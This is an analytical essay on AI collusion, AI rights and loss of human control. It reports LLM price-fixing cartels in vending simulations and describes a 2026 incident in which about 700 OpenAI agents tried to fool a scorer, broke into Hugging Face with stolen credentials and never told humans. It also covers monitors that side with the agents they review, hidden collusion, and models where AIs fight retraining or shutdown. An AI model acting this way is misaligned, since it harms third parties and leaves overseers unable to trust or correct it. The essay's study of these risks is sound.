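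Several Claude models have tried to fix prices in the Arena. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in an early 2026 contest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. The tendency to collude fell and then rose within a few months, so training probably affects it a good deal, and more capable models will not necessarily collude more.

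Fable 5's second plan looked more like domination than collusion. The plan was to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on Fable 5 for supplies, so that Fable 5 could dictate the competitor's prices.

In July 2026 Andon Labs ran a contest between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, each model knew the others were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. All three were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by the blogger Reece (2026). As soon as the others agreed, the account says, Sol cut its price to $2.14.

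Suppose 300 customers all buy from the cheapest machine. At the agreed price, each seller would sell 100 bottles and make $65. If Sol alone charged $2.14, it could sell all 300 and make $192. The others could then match its price, but Sol would keep what it had already earned.

Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements over the year, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in the solo version, which some accounts, including Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), mistakenly give as its winning balance in the competition.

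These models could reach an agreement with strangers in a few emails, but they often couldn't keep it. That is good news for customers, and it gives some support to the hope that rival AIs would betray one another in a larger plot. However, the models had no way to make binding commitments, and most arguments for an AI coalition assume that future systems would have one. The money was also imaginary, and Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models knew they were in a simulation. A person who cheats in a video game may be honest at work, but Andon Labs' co-founder thinks it is less clear that models separate simulated and real situations so reliably.

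### Games and shared resources

In "Playing repeated games with large language models" (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues had language models play short repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 protected its own interests well, but it never cooperated again after the other player defected once, even if that player cooperated in every later round. It did badly in a game in which two players want to do the same activity but prefer different ones, like a couple choosing between football and ballet. People often solve this by taking turns, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

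That last result is a reason not to rely on such failures, because the model apparently had much of the ability it needed but didn't use it until someone changed the prompt.

Models can also write programs that read each other's code before they play. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, some of these programs cooperated and others tried to deceive.

Cooperation is harder in larger groups. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in "Cooperate or Collapse" (2024). In one version, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. The copies can safely catch 50 tonnes a month, or 10 each. If each catches 15, only 25 tonnes are left, which grow to 50 by the next month. If each then tried to catch 15 again, they would empty the lake.

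Most groups of identical models exhausted their shared resource within the simulated year, even though the copies could discuss their plans. Even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of its runs. Being copies was not enough to make the models cooperate, even with a common interest in restraint. They also needed to work out the long-term effects of their actions, which many couldn't do.

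Some models cooperate much better than others. In "Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents" (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of 12 copies of the same model play a game in which whatever one gives away is worth twice as much to the recipient. The most successful half survived into the next generation, and new agents learned from the survivors' strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations and used punishment to discourage selfishness. Groups of GPT-4o did not become cooperative.

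In 2025 Alex Duffy of the media company Every had models from several developers play Diplomacy, a board game that gives players reasons to form alliances and to break them. In one game, OpenAI's o3 organised an alliance against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was close to winning. To recruit Claude Opus 4, o3 promised a four-way draw, which the rules do not allow, then betrayed Claude and won. Rivals united against the leader, which fits the economic view, but the organiser of the alliance then took the leader's place. This is only an illustration from one game, and betrayal is a normal part of Diplomacy.

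Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that greater ability will not by itself make AIs cooperative. Developers train models on tasks that do not react to what the model does, whereas people, companies and other AIs adapt. The researchers imagine rival booking agents that reserve restaurant tables their users may not need. Each agent does its job well, but their combined reservations lead restaurants to overbook, and hundreds of people end up without dinner although some tables are empty.

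If this is right, AIs trained in the usual way might be bad at conspiring as well as at managing a fishery. But the argument is about whole societies finding arrangements that benefit everyone, which is much harder than a few agents finding one that benefits themselves. Trivedi and colleagues cite Calvano's pricing programs as an example of the harm that can result. Most of the failures in games also come from 2023 and 2024 models, and newer agents worked together on a far larger scale in July 2026.

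### The attack on Hugging Face

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents to test how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

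The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible, and most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had an impossible task. On the evening of 8 July, one of these agents asked for ideas in a message on an internal system that other agents could also reach. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

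The agents tried to fool the program that would score their work. They expected it to read a record of how each agent had found its answer and fail any that had cheated. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had worked out within hours of finding one another. Instead, they spent days on a large, unnecessary joint project.

The agents organised the project quickly. One agent with a large budget gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of their work to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from it directly or indirectly. Agents set up personal mailboxes, named owners for shared tasks, and let others veto risky steps. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

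They also made mistakes. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. Others announced patterns in the computer crashes and made confident predictions that proved false. By 13 July they still had no general way to fool the scoring program they had imagined.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the group by running experiments that could end their own runs. A few agents recruited volunteers and pressured those who were reluctant. Many of the volunteers thought they would fail anyway because they had already seen an answer they weren't supposed to have. One still had a very large budget left, but after others urged it to go ahead, it decided that its prospects were poor enough to make the sacrifice rational.

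The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. The agents were looking for private company data that might show how the scoring worked. On 11 July, hundreds of them stopped their other work to break into the company's systems, and about 700 took part in total. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined.

Many of the agents that joined recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators describe only one agent that refused to take part at all, because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but continued to use stolen access. The agents could restrain one another but very rarely did. In one case, a third agent asked the group for permission to email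 a researcher about some private data, and obeyed when another agent vetoed this as manipulation.

Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was happening, and none did. Some thought it wasn't their task. Others saw no way to report it and didn't look for one, and a few posted their concerns on the message board instead.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered its part in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

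OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. Even after Hugging Face shut the agents out, some then broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face stopped the attack by controlling its own systems, and rivalry among the agents played no part. This is closer to the ordinary resistance by outsiders that Hanson expects.

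### Copies and rivals

All of these agents belonged to one developer. About 95% were copies of an internal research model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The case is therefore strong evidence about how copies of a model coordinate, but much weaker evidence about how rival developers' systems would.

The agents also had little reason to compete. If one of them passed its test, the others could still pass theirs, so an agent lost nothing by sharing a trick that worked for everyone. An agent from a competing company, working on a different task, would have had less reason to help. In the vending-machine contest, by contrast, each model gained sales partly by taking them from the others, and the agreements kept breaking down.

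Training may also explain some of the cooperation. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had learned to work with other agents in certain situations, but the investigation did not cover how this affected the agents. If that training was the main cause, a developer could reduce the problem by changing it. The problem is probably not limited to OpenAI, though, since Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

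People disagree about how alarming the agents' motives were. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that each agent was trying very hard to finish its task and found communication and concealment useful. This explanation fits the investigators' evidence better than any wish for power, and Christiano likewise thinks current training produces models that want high scores (Christiano and Wiblin). But it is only partly reassuring, because agents that cooperate to finish their tasks would cooperate whenever it looked useful, whether or not they cared about one another.

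The attack also took place under unusual conditions, because the models were running with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on the company's commercial products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. The investigators did not examine this claim, but thought the filters OpenAI had switched off for the test would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents that customers use, but less so about a developer's internal agents, which are the most likely to have early access to the strongest models.

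The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, six of them close to ones METR had already proposed for such cases. But OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* still thought the terms were far too restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and independence that American authorities have after a plane crash.

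### AIs that check other AIs

None of the agents reported the attack to people, which is a bad sign for any plan that relies on AIs to inform on one another. But nobody had asked them to act as inspectors or offered to reward them for it. The investigation did use an AI as an inspector, with mixed results.

The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, most extremely long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's software under an innocent description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy review the case, it suggested that the first copy had been too harsh,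 partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

The investigators saw no evidence that Sol was lying to protect the attackers, but said they might not have noticed if it had been. Ordinary misjudgement is more likely, since Sol also made plain mistakes such as overlooking a large amount of data. But this still means that an inspector can fail without colluding, because it thinks too much like the agent it is inspecting.

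Earlier research found a milder bias of the same kind. In "LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng asked models to grade summaries written by themselves, by other models and by people. The models tended to rate their own summaries higher even when human judges thought the summaries equally good, and models that were better at recognising their own writing showed a stronger preference for it. This bias is much less serious than hiding another AI's crime, but it is a good reason to use inspectors from different developers and to compare their verdicts with human verdicts on a sample of cases.

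Inspectors could also miss messages hidden in ordinary text. Sumeet Motwani and colleagues tested this in "Secret Collusion among AI Agents" (2024), which includes an example of two trading agents that try to share inside information without their overseer noticing. The models of the time had limited success even when told to hide their messages, though GPT-4 did much better than earlier models. The agents in July 2026 mostly didn't need to hide their messages, because for days nobody stopped them from writing to each other openly.

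The table sorts the main results by who cooperated and whether anyone had prompted them to. Diplomacy counts as prompted because the game depends on alliances.

| | Same model or developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | GPT-4 agents had limited success at hiding messages from an overseer | Models in Diplomacy united against the leader, then one betrayed its ally |
| Unprompted | Calvano's programs and copies of GPT-4 kept prices above the competitive level | Models in the Vending-Bench Arena agreed to fix prices, but often broke their agreements |
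| Unprompted | Most groups of copies sharing a fishery or similar resource exhausted it | |
| Unprompted | About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face together, and none alerted a human | |

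## Whether law, property and trade would protect humans

If AIs remain rivals and none can overpower the rest, they would need to settle disputes over chips, land and debts without fighting. Hanson thinks they would use law to do this, and that the same law would protect people.

### Retiring among strangers

In 2009 Hanson asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they would want in future. Most wanted weak, stupid robots that were easy to kill and had no aims of their own. Hanson thought this was like preferring sickly, unskilled immigrants so as to feel superior to them. Someone who had to emigrate would look for a country where she could earn a living, buy good things cheaply and keep what she owned. By the same reasoning, he argued, people should want robots that are capable and law-abiding, and needn't care much what else the robots value.

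Hanson compared planning for the later period, when robots are far more capable than people, to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she mainly needs her savings to be safe. A British pensioner in Spain may share few of her neighbours' values, and they could easily overpower her, but the same courts protect her flat and theirs. Hanson argued that if robots dealt with people under the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on their investments for a long time.

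Hanson developed the argument in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that a powerful AI with the wrong values would be a disaster. Hanson answered that people already use trade, contracts and treaties to live in peace with foreigners whose values differ from theirs. These arrangements require each side to know what behaviour to expect from the other, but not to share its goals. He recommended that people and AIs live among each other, so that many alliances include both, and that they use the same institutions with as few formal distinctions as possible.

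### When taking property pays

Hanson said little about why strong AIs would keep to a law that protected weak people. Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, at first doubted that they would, then partly changed her mind. She began with the obvious calculation. An AI that is able to take someone's property gains by doing so if

G > C + T

An AI gains more by seizing property than by trading with its owner when G − C > T, where G is what the AI could make from the property, C is the cost of seizing it, and T is what the AI would gain from trade. If a farmer's land is worth $100,000 to an AI, seizing it costs $20,000 and trade with the farmer would bring $30,000, the AI gains $80,000 by taking the land, which is $50,000 more than it would gain by trading. Progress in AI makes this more likely, because a more capable AI can make more from the land, seize it at lower cost and manage without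 the farmer.

Grace pointed out that this calculation involves only one AI and one person. Law adds a large group committed to taking the victim's side. If that group has a 50% chance of catching the AI and would impose a $200,000 penalty, C rises from $20,000 to $120,000 and the AI leaves the farmer alone.

The AIs that hold most of the power might still agree to strip humans of legal protection and seize their property. Like Hanson, Grace thought such a seizure would be hard to organise, because anyone who hears the plan can report it. It would also set a precedent that could later be used against some of the AIs that took part.

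The risk of setting a precedent protects people's property best when they own a small share of the world's wealth, which suits Hanson's retirees. Suppose 100 equal AIs own everything that people don't, so each would hold 1% of the world's wealth after seizing people's property. If people had owned 5%, each AI would have held 0.95% beforehand. An AI that cares only about its expected wealth should then join the seizure only if its chance of later losing everything is below 5%. If people had owned half, each AI would double its wealth and should accept any risk below 50%. AIs have the most to gain at the start, when people own nearly everything, but they are also weakest then.

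The precedent deters AIs only if they think they could be the next victims. Grace warned that a clear line between people and AIs would weaken that fear, because the looters could treat people as a special case and stop there. The line would also help each AI guess whose side the others would take, so they could coordinate with fewer dangerous conversations. She therefore thought separate laws for people and AIs would be a terrible idea, and that a great variety of robots and human-machine mixtures would be safer. She conceded that people's restraint towards the weak may come partly from compassion, which AIs might not have.

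### Rights for AIs

Present law treats AIs as property rather than as owners. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that this makes a violent conflict more likely. They consider an AI that is roughly as capable as a person and has somewhat different aims from its owner. The owner wants to retrain or replace the AI, and the police would help the owner if it resisted. To keep its aims, the AI would have to disable everyone who might help the owner.

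Their model gives these payoffs, with the AIs' first and the humans' second:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Switching the AIs off or retraining them counts as an attack by humans. The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked.

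Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect the worst. A right not to be deleted helps only a little, since owners could still make the AIs work for them all day. In the version of the model with this right, AIs get 1,500 from obeying an owner who exploits them and 1,000 from mutual attack, so they obey. If they valued life under such an owner at 900, they would fight. They would also have reason to doubt that people would keep the promise not to delete them once it became expensive.

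Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue those who harm them. A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But a court can enforce a small bargain, such as a vaccine design in return for computing time. In their model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 bargains each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack.

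This result holds only if the players are very patient. The model values a gain in the distant future as much as a gain today, and Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just mean more bargains were needed. But if the players discount the future too heavily, no number of bargains is enough. By the repeated-game formula, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − d), where d is the weight on each round relative to the previous one. This exceeds 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. At d = 0.999, endless trade is worth 3,000, so a surprise attack is worth more. With one bargain a day, an AI could discount the future by about 20% a year and still meet the threshold, which is quite undemanding. With one bargain a year, it would have to value gains over the next century almost as much as gains today. The payoffs are invented, but in any version the gains from trade have to arrive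 quickly compared with what there is to seize.

In response to a question from Filan in the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib agreed that a predictable date in the near future when people would have nothing left to trade could cause a conflict now. Both sides would expect to fight on that date, so each would want to strike first.

Mutual attack also remains a possible equilibrium after AIs gain rights, because neither side wants to trade while the other attacks. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only when the other side's chance of attacking is below 50%. If trade is worth 14,000, the limit is 90%. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while people could still easily control AIs and profit from all their work. Giving up that profit would be good evidence that people meant to keep trading.

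Salib and Goldstein admit that their proposal has serious limits. An AI strong enough to win with few losses would have no reason to keep the bargain, and AIs might use their earnings to become that strong. They would therefore deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, and would forbid them to buy weapons or improve themselves without human oversight. AIs that broke these rules could lose money or the right to trade, which would penalize only AIs that had money or trade to lose.

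The model also treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another, so it leaves out how other AIs would respond to an attack. Hanson thinks they would punish the attacker, but they might also join it.

Even if peace lasts, people might not get much from it. As in Fearon's account of war between states, neither side would accept less than it could expect from fighting. Suppose the AIs had a 95% chance of winning and war would destroy 2% of all resources. By fighting, the AIs could expect to end up with about 93% of resources and people with about 5%, so both sides would prefer peace only if it gave people between about 5% and 7%.

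### Barnett's case for freedom

Barnett supports this approach in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He expects the first AIs with independent aims to be too weak to take over. If their owners can delete them, those AIs have good reason to hide their aims or escape. If the law lets them own property, an AI that wants paperclips can earn money and buy them openly, whereas theft might get it imprisoned or switched off. He adds that if AIs turn out to be loyal, people will lose little by freeing them, because the AIs can give their earnings away. He would also keep some technical controls.

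*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) supports part of this with a formula. An AI receives a reward r in each period and values each period's reward at 99% of the previous one's. If people have a 1% chance of shutting it down in each period, obedience is worth about 50r to the AI. A takeover, which the model assumes always succeeds, is worth 99r minus whatever the AI loses in carrying it out, so takeover is the better choice if those losses are below about 49r. With no chance of shutdown, obedience is worth 100r and takeover is never the better choice.

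But in this model the AI gains only safety from a takeover. If it also doubled its reward by taking other people's resources, a takeover would be worth 198r minus its cost. An AI that nobody threatened would then attack if the cost were below 98r. Legal freedom removes the motive of self-defence, but an ambitious AI would still have a reason to take other people's property.

A commenter under Barnett's post similarly objected that an AI will look for ways to break any law it would benefit from breaking. For example, owning property would help an AI that wants paperclips get more of them, but owning property and secretly releasing a disease might get it even more. Barnett replied that people also have conflicting aims and mostly live in peace, because good laws make cooperation worthwhile. The commenter thought this overlooked how strongly most people want to fit in, which keeps them from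 even considering elaborate crimes.

The commenter imagined an AI that could double its wealth by making the people who manage a contract fall ill and die. It has a 40% chance of getting caught. If it loses everything when caught, it still ends up with 1.2 times its original wealth on average, so it goes ahead. The police would have to solve more than half of such crimes to deter it. The objection is persuasive for crimes that one AI can commit in secret. Barnett's reply works better for open theft, because everyone can see who now has the property.

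Competition among developers is another obstacle. A company that has spent billions of dollars training an AI has little reason to let it keep its wages, and a company that let its AI keep them would struggle against rivals that didn't. Governments would probably have to require every developer to grant AIs the same rights.

### What people would have to sell

Trade protects people only while they have something that AIs want. The old economic principle of comparative advantage suggests that human work could still have value when AIs do everything better, though many people assume it will be worthless. Salib and Goldstein explain the principle with Alice, a tax lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour, and Betty, an accountant. Alice could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because half an hour of her own time is worth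 $500.

Noah Smith applied this argument to AI in 2024. If chips are scarce and an AI can use them for something extremely valuable, it will hire people for other jobs, even ones it could do better itself. Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI whose goal is to discover as many prime numbers as possible. It would hire a person to look after its servers rather than use computing time on the job, and in return it might offer something it can easily produce, such as the formula for a vaccine.

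The example of Alice and Betty also shows the limit of the argument, because Alice would never pay Betty more than $500. In the same way, an AI won't pay a person more than it would cost to do the work itself:

highest hourly wage = computing needed for an hour of human work × price of computing

If a robot controlled by one chip can clean ten server racks an hour and a person can clean five, an hour of the person's work saves half an hour on the chip. If the chip rents for $60 an hour, the person can earn at most $30 an hour, ignoring the cost of the robot. If it rents for $3, the limit is $1.50. If better software then lets the same chip clean 100 racks an hour, the limit falls to 15 cents. Ten hours of work would then bring in at most $1.50, half the World Bank's daily line for extreme poverty.

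Smith's argument suggests that the rent would not stay at $3. If software made each chip twenty times as useful for everything, customers would bid up the rent on chips, and wages might hold steady. But high rents encourage companies to build more chip factories, which would push rents back down. Wages would hold up best if AI became very valuable while chips stayed scarce. Some customers would also pay extra for a human nurse or musician, and the formula doesn't apply to those jobs.

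In the interview with Filan, Salib agreed that comparative advantage could still leave people with wages too low to live on. Filan added that an AI might find it harder to explain a job to a person than to do the job itself. Salib and Goldstein discuss a worse possibility, in which AIs are short of energy and want it more than anything else. Keeping human workers alive would use some of that energy, so the AIs would do better to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark".

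Hanson notes that most horses could not earn enough to cover their upkeep once cars arrived. They presumably still had a comparative advantage at something, but it wasn't enough to support them. Unlike horses, people can own shares, land and chips. Hanson thinks modest savings now and secure property rights later could support many descendants, and the arithmetic is plausible if AI makes the economy grow very fast. At a return of 20% a year, $1,000 becomes about $38,000 in 20 years.

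Income from property would then matter much more than wages, but the poorest half of the world's people own about 2% of its wealth. Even a law that protected property perfectly would leave billions of people dependent on gifts or on taxes that others paid. Some owners could also lose out if rich AIs bid up the price of land and energy. A farmer who owned her fields would benefit, but a pensioner with a fixed income and a rented flat might no longer be able to afford food.

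### Hens, mice and colonies

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would recognise people as owners. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of their book, they imagine two AIs that agree to leave each other's things alone. The agreement doesn't require them to accept that most of the Earth belongs to people. An AI that took human property would look no more dishonest to other AIs than a farmer who takes eggs from a hen looks to his neighbours. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs might inspect one another's minds, in which case they wouldn't need to judge one another by how they treated people.

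Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. The mice choose by running across a board with the options written on it, and the human residents are supposed to obey. Nobody could predict when this arrangement would collapse or what would replace it, but people would surely end up in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares think a world in which slow, weak humans own nearly everything would be just as unstable.

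Both comparisons leave out how AIs would acquire their property. Farmers don't buy their property from their animals, but an AI might buy its chips from a human company and hold shares in others. If AIs declared human titles void, they would cast doubt on their own titles to anything they had bought from people. They could avoid this problem by agreeing that AIs keep whatever they already have and that everything else is free to take. William the Conqueror did something similar in England after 1066. He claimed to be the lawful heir and kept much of English law. His officials recorded who had owned each estate before he arrived, but by the time they finished, most of the land belonged to his followers.

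European colonisation is a closer comparison, because it involved many rivals. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed to divide newly discovered lands outside Europe along a line in the Atlantic, without consulting the people who lived there. In 1900 eight powers, including Britain, France, Germany and Russia, sent troops to crush the Boxer uprising in China, and 14 years later Germany was at war with the other three. European governments generally respected each other's claims more than those of the people they colonised, because another European power could fight back. The law that kept the peace among Europeans usually didn't protect Africans or Native Americans, and relying on it could be disastrous for them.

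Hanson could reply that most colonised peoples never shared their conquerors' institutions, but that reply fits the Cherokee less well. By 1830 they had a written constitution, a newspaper and prosperous farms, and they traded with white settlers and used American courts. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their land. Georgia defied the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. In 1838 soldiers forced out most of the remaining Cherokee, and thousands died.

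The settlers gained good farmland and gold deposits that had recently been discovered. They also had little reason to fear that the government would take their own farms next, because the law clearly distinguished them from the Cherokee. This is the danger Grace described.

### When the strong respect the weak

The strong have also left weak people's property alone in many cases. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreigners in the United States can't vote in federal elections, yet courts enforce their contracts and the government doesn't tax away everything they earn. If it did, foreigners would stop investing and working there. Courts also carry out the wishes of the dead, who can't retaliate or offer anything in return. They do this partly because the living want their own wills honoured.

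Salib and Goldstein also cite research on trade and peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have had less religious violence. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies linking it to conflict. These studies are fair evidence that trade helps keep the peace among people of similar ability who remain useful to each other. They are much weaker evidence about AIs that need people less every year. Trade doesn't always keep the peace even between equals, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

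Those who break a shared legal system may escape most of the harm this causes. The Portuguese Inquisition, in an account that Salib and Goldstein quote, seized the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent. When it imprisoned a merchant, his creditors could not recover their money, and foreigners became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. The country's trade suffered, but the Inquisition kept the confiscated wealth and used it to find more victims. An AI that seized human property could also keep all of the gain while every other AI shared the damage to credit and trust.

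AIs would have a self-interested reason to protect the property of the weak. At the recent pace of progress, each model falls behind newer ones within months. An AI that wanted to keep its property would benefit from a rule that the strong must respect what the weak own, since it would soon be one of the weak. Such a rule would protect people too, unless AIs could easily limit it to themselves.

People would be much safer if most AIs acted faithfully for human owners. A bank's AI would then defend the bank's deposits, and most of the AIs that enforce the law would resist a plan to rob people because their owners would be among the victims. The loyal AIs would need to hold most of the power, which is a less demanding requirement than aligning every AI. But it still relies on alignment, which competition was supposed to make less necessary.

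A legal order is likely to include people as long as the AIs that hold most of the power would lose more than they gained by excluding them. People can increase those losses. Salib and Goldstein suggest defences that would shut down hostile AIs or cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. These wouldn't have to work every time, because a 30% chance of losing everything would deter an AI that was already doing well under the law.

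Wages could stop protecting people within a few years if computing becomes cheap. Shared ownership could protect them for much longer, because people and AIs that hold shares in the same companies both lose if someone seizes those companies. But people would lose much of this protection if AIs stopped relying on human courts. A commercial lawsuit often takes years, and AIs that signed thousands of contracts an hour would want a faster way to settle disputes. Competing firms would have good commercial reasons to provide one. If people couldn't use the new system, AIs could let human courts decay without putting their own property at risk.

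## How humans could lose control without a takeover

Competition could take many decisions away from people besides how to settle commercial disputes. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers beats one that waits for a manager to decide, and the same may be true of an army that lets AI pick targets instead of waiting for an officer. People could lose their say in what happens even if AIs and firms go on competing as Hanson hopes, with no runaway leader and no conspiracy.

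Losing control this way differs from an AI seizing power against people's will because people would agree to each step, though most might reject the result. It also differs from ordinary reliance on machines. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. For example, a city with an automated power grid still has control if its engineers could run the grid by hand.

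### Why institutions serve people now

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of this danger. It argues that institutions serve people for two reasons. First, people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. Second, institutions need people's work, money and cooperation, so they harm themselves if they treat people too badly. The second reason may matter more, and it is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

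Consumer spending is about 70% of American economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. If AI did that work, the money would go elsewhere, and firms would serve whoever received it. Firms might switch to AI even if it were only slightly better, because they can copy an AI for the cost of the computing, while a person takes years to train. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but not for software. Students and companies may stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which would speed up that replacement.

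Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer, but most economic activity no longer has anything to do with what they want. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food and energy in a booming economy.

Culture has also depended on people. Ideas can spread without being good for the people who hold them, but until now every idea has needed people to hold it and pass it on. The Shakers, an American religious sect, forbade sex and had to rely on converts. They had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful now. If AIs could pass on a harmful belief and act on it, the belief could persist after the people it harmed were gone.

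The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its conversations, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of instructions could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. This is weak evidence of a culture that no longer depends on people, since Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating. Companies have also learned to suppress it.

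Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated armies. Soldiers can also refuse orders, as some did in Moscow in 1991. AI could supply the revenue, staff the offices and police the streets, and a government would then have much less reason to fear its citizens.

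Influence between institutions can protect people or work against them. The state might protect people from a bad economy, and public opinion might protect them from a bad state, but tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. A remedy can also move the problem from one institution to another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could afford food again, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

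### Two earlier accounts

Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning is best at pursuing goals people can measure. A police force can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. An AI trained only to lower that number would use whichever method worked better. For a while, people would notice such tricks and change the targets. Once the system became too complex for them, they would need AI to find the tricks, and that AI would also have to be trained on something measurable. In Christiano's account, investors still own profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

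The second half of his essay connects this slow decline to a sudden one. Some AIs might learn to seek influence and behave well only while that helped them. A war or cyberattack might then cause so many automated systems to fail together that people couldn't recover. People could also lose control quietly. Generals might give an order and nothing would happen. Gradual dependence can therefore make a takeover easier, even if the dependence is not itself a takeover.

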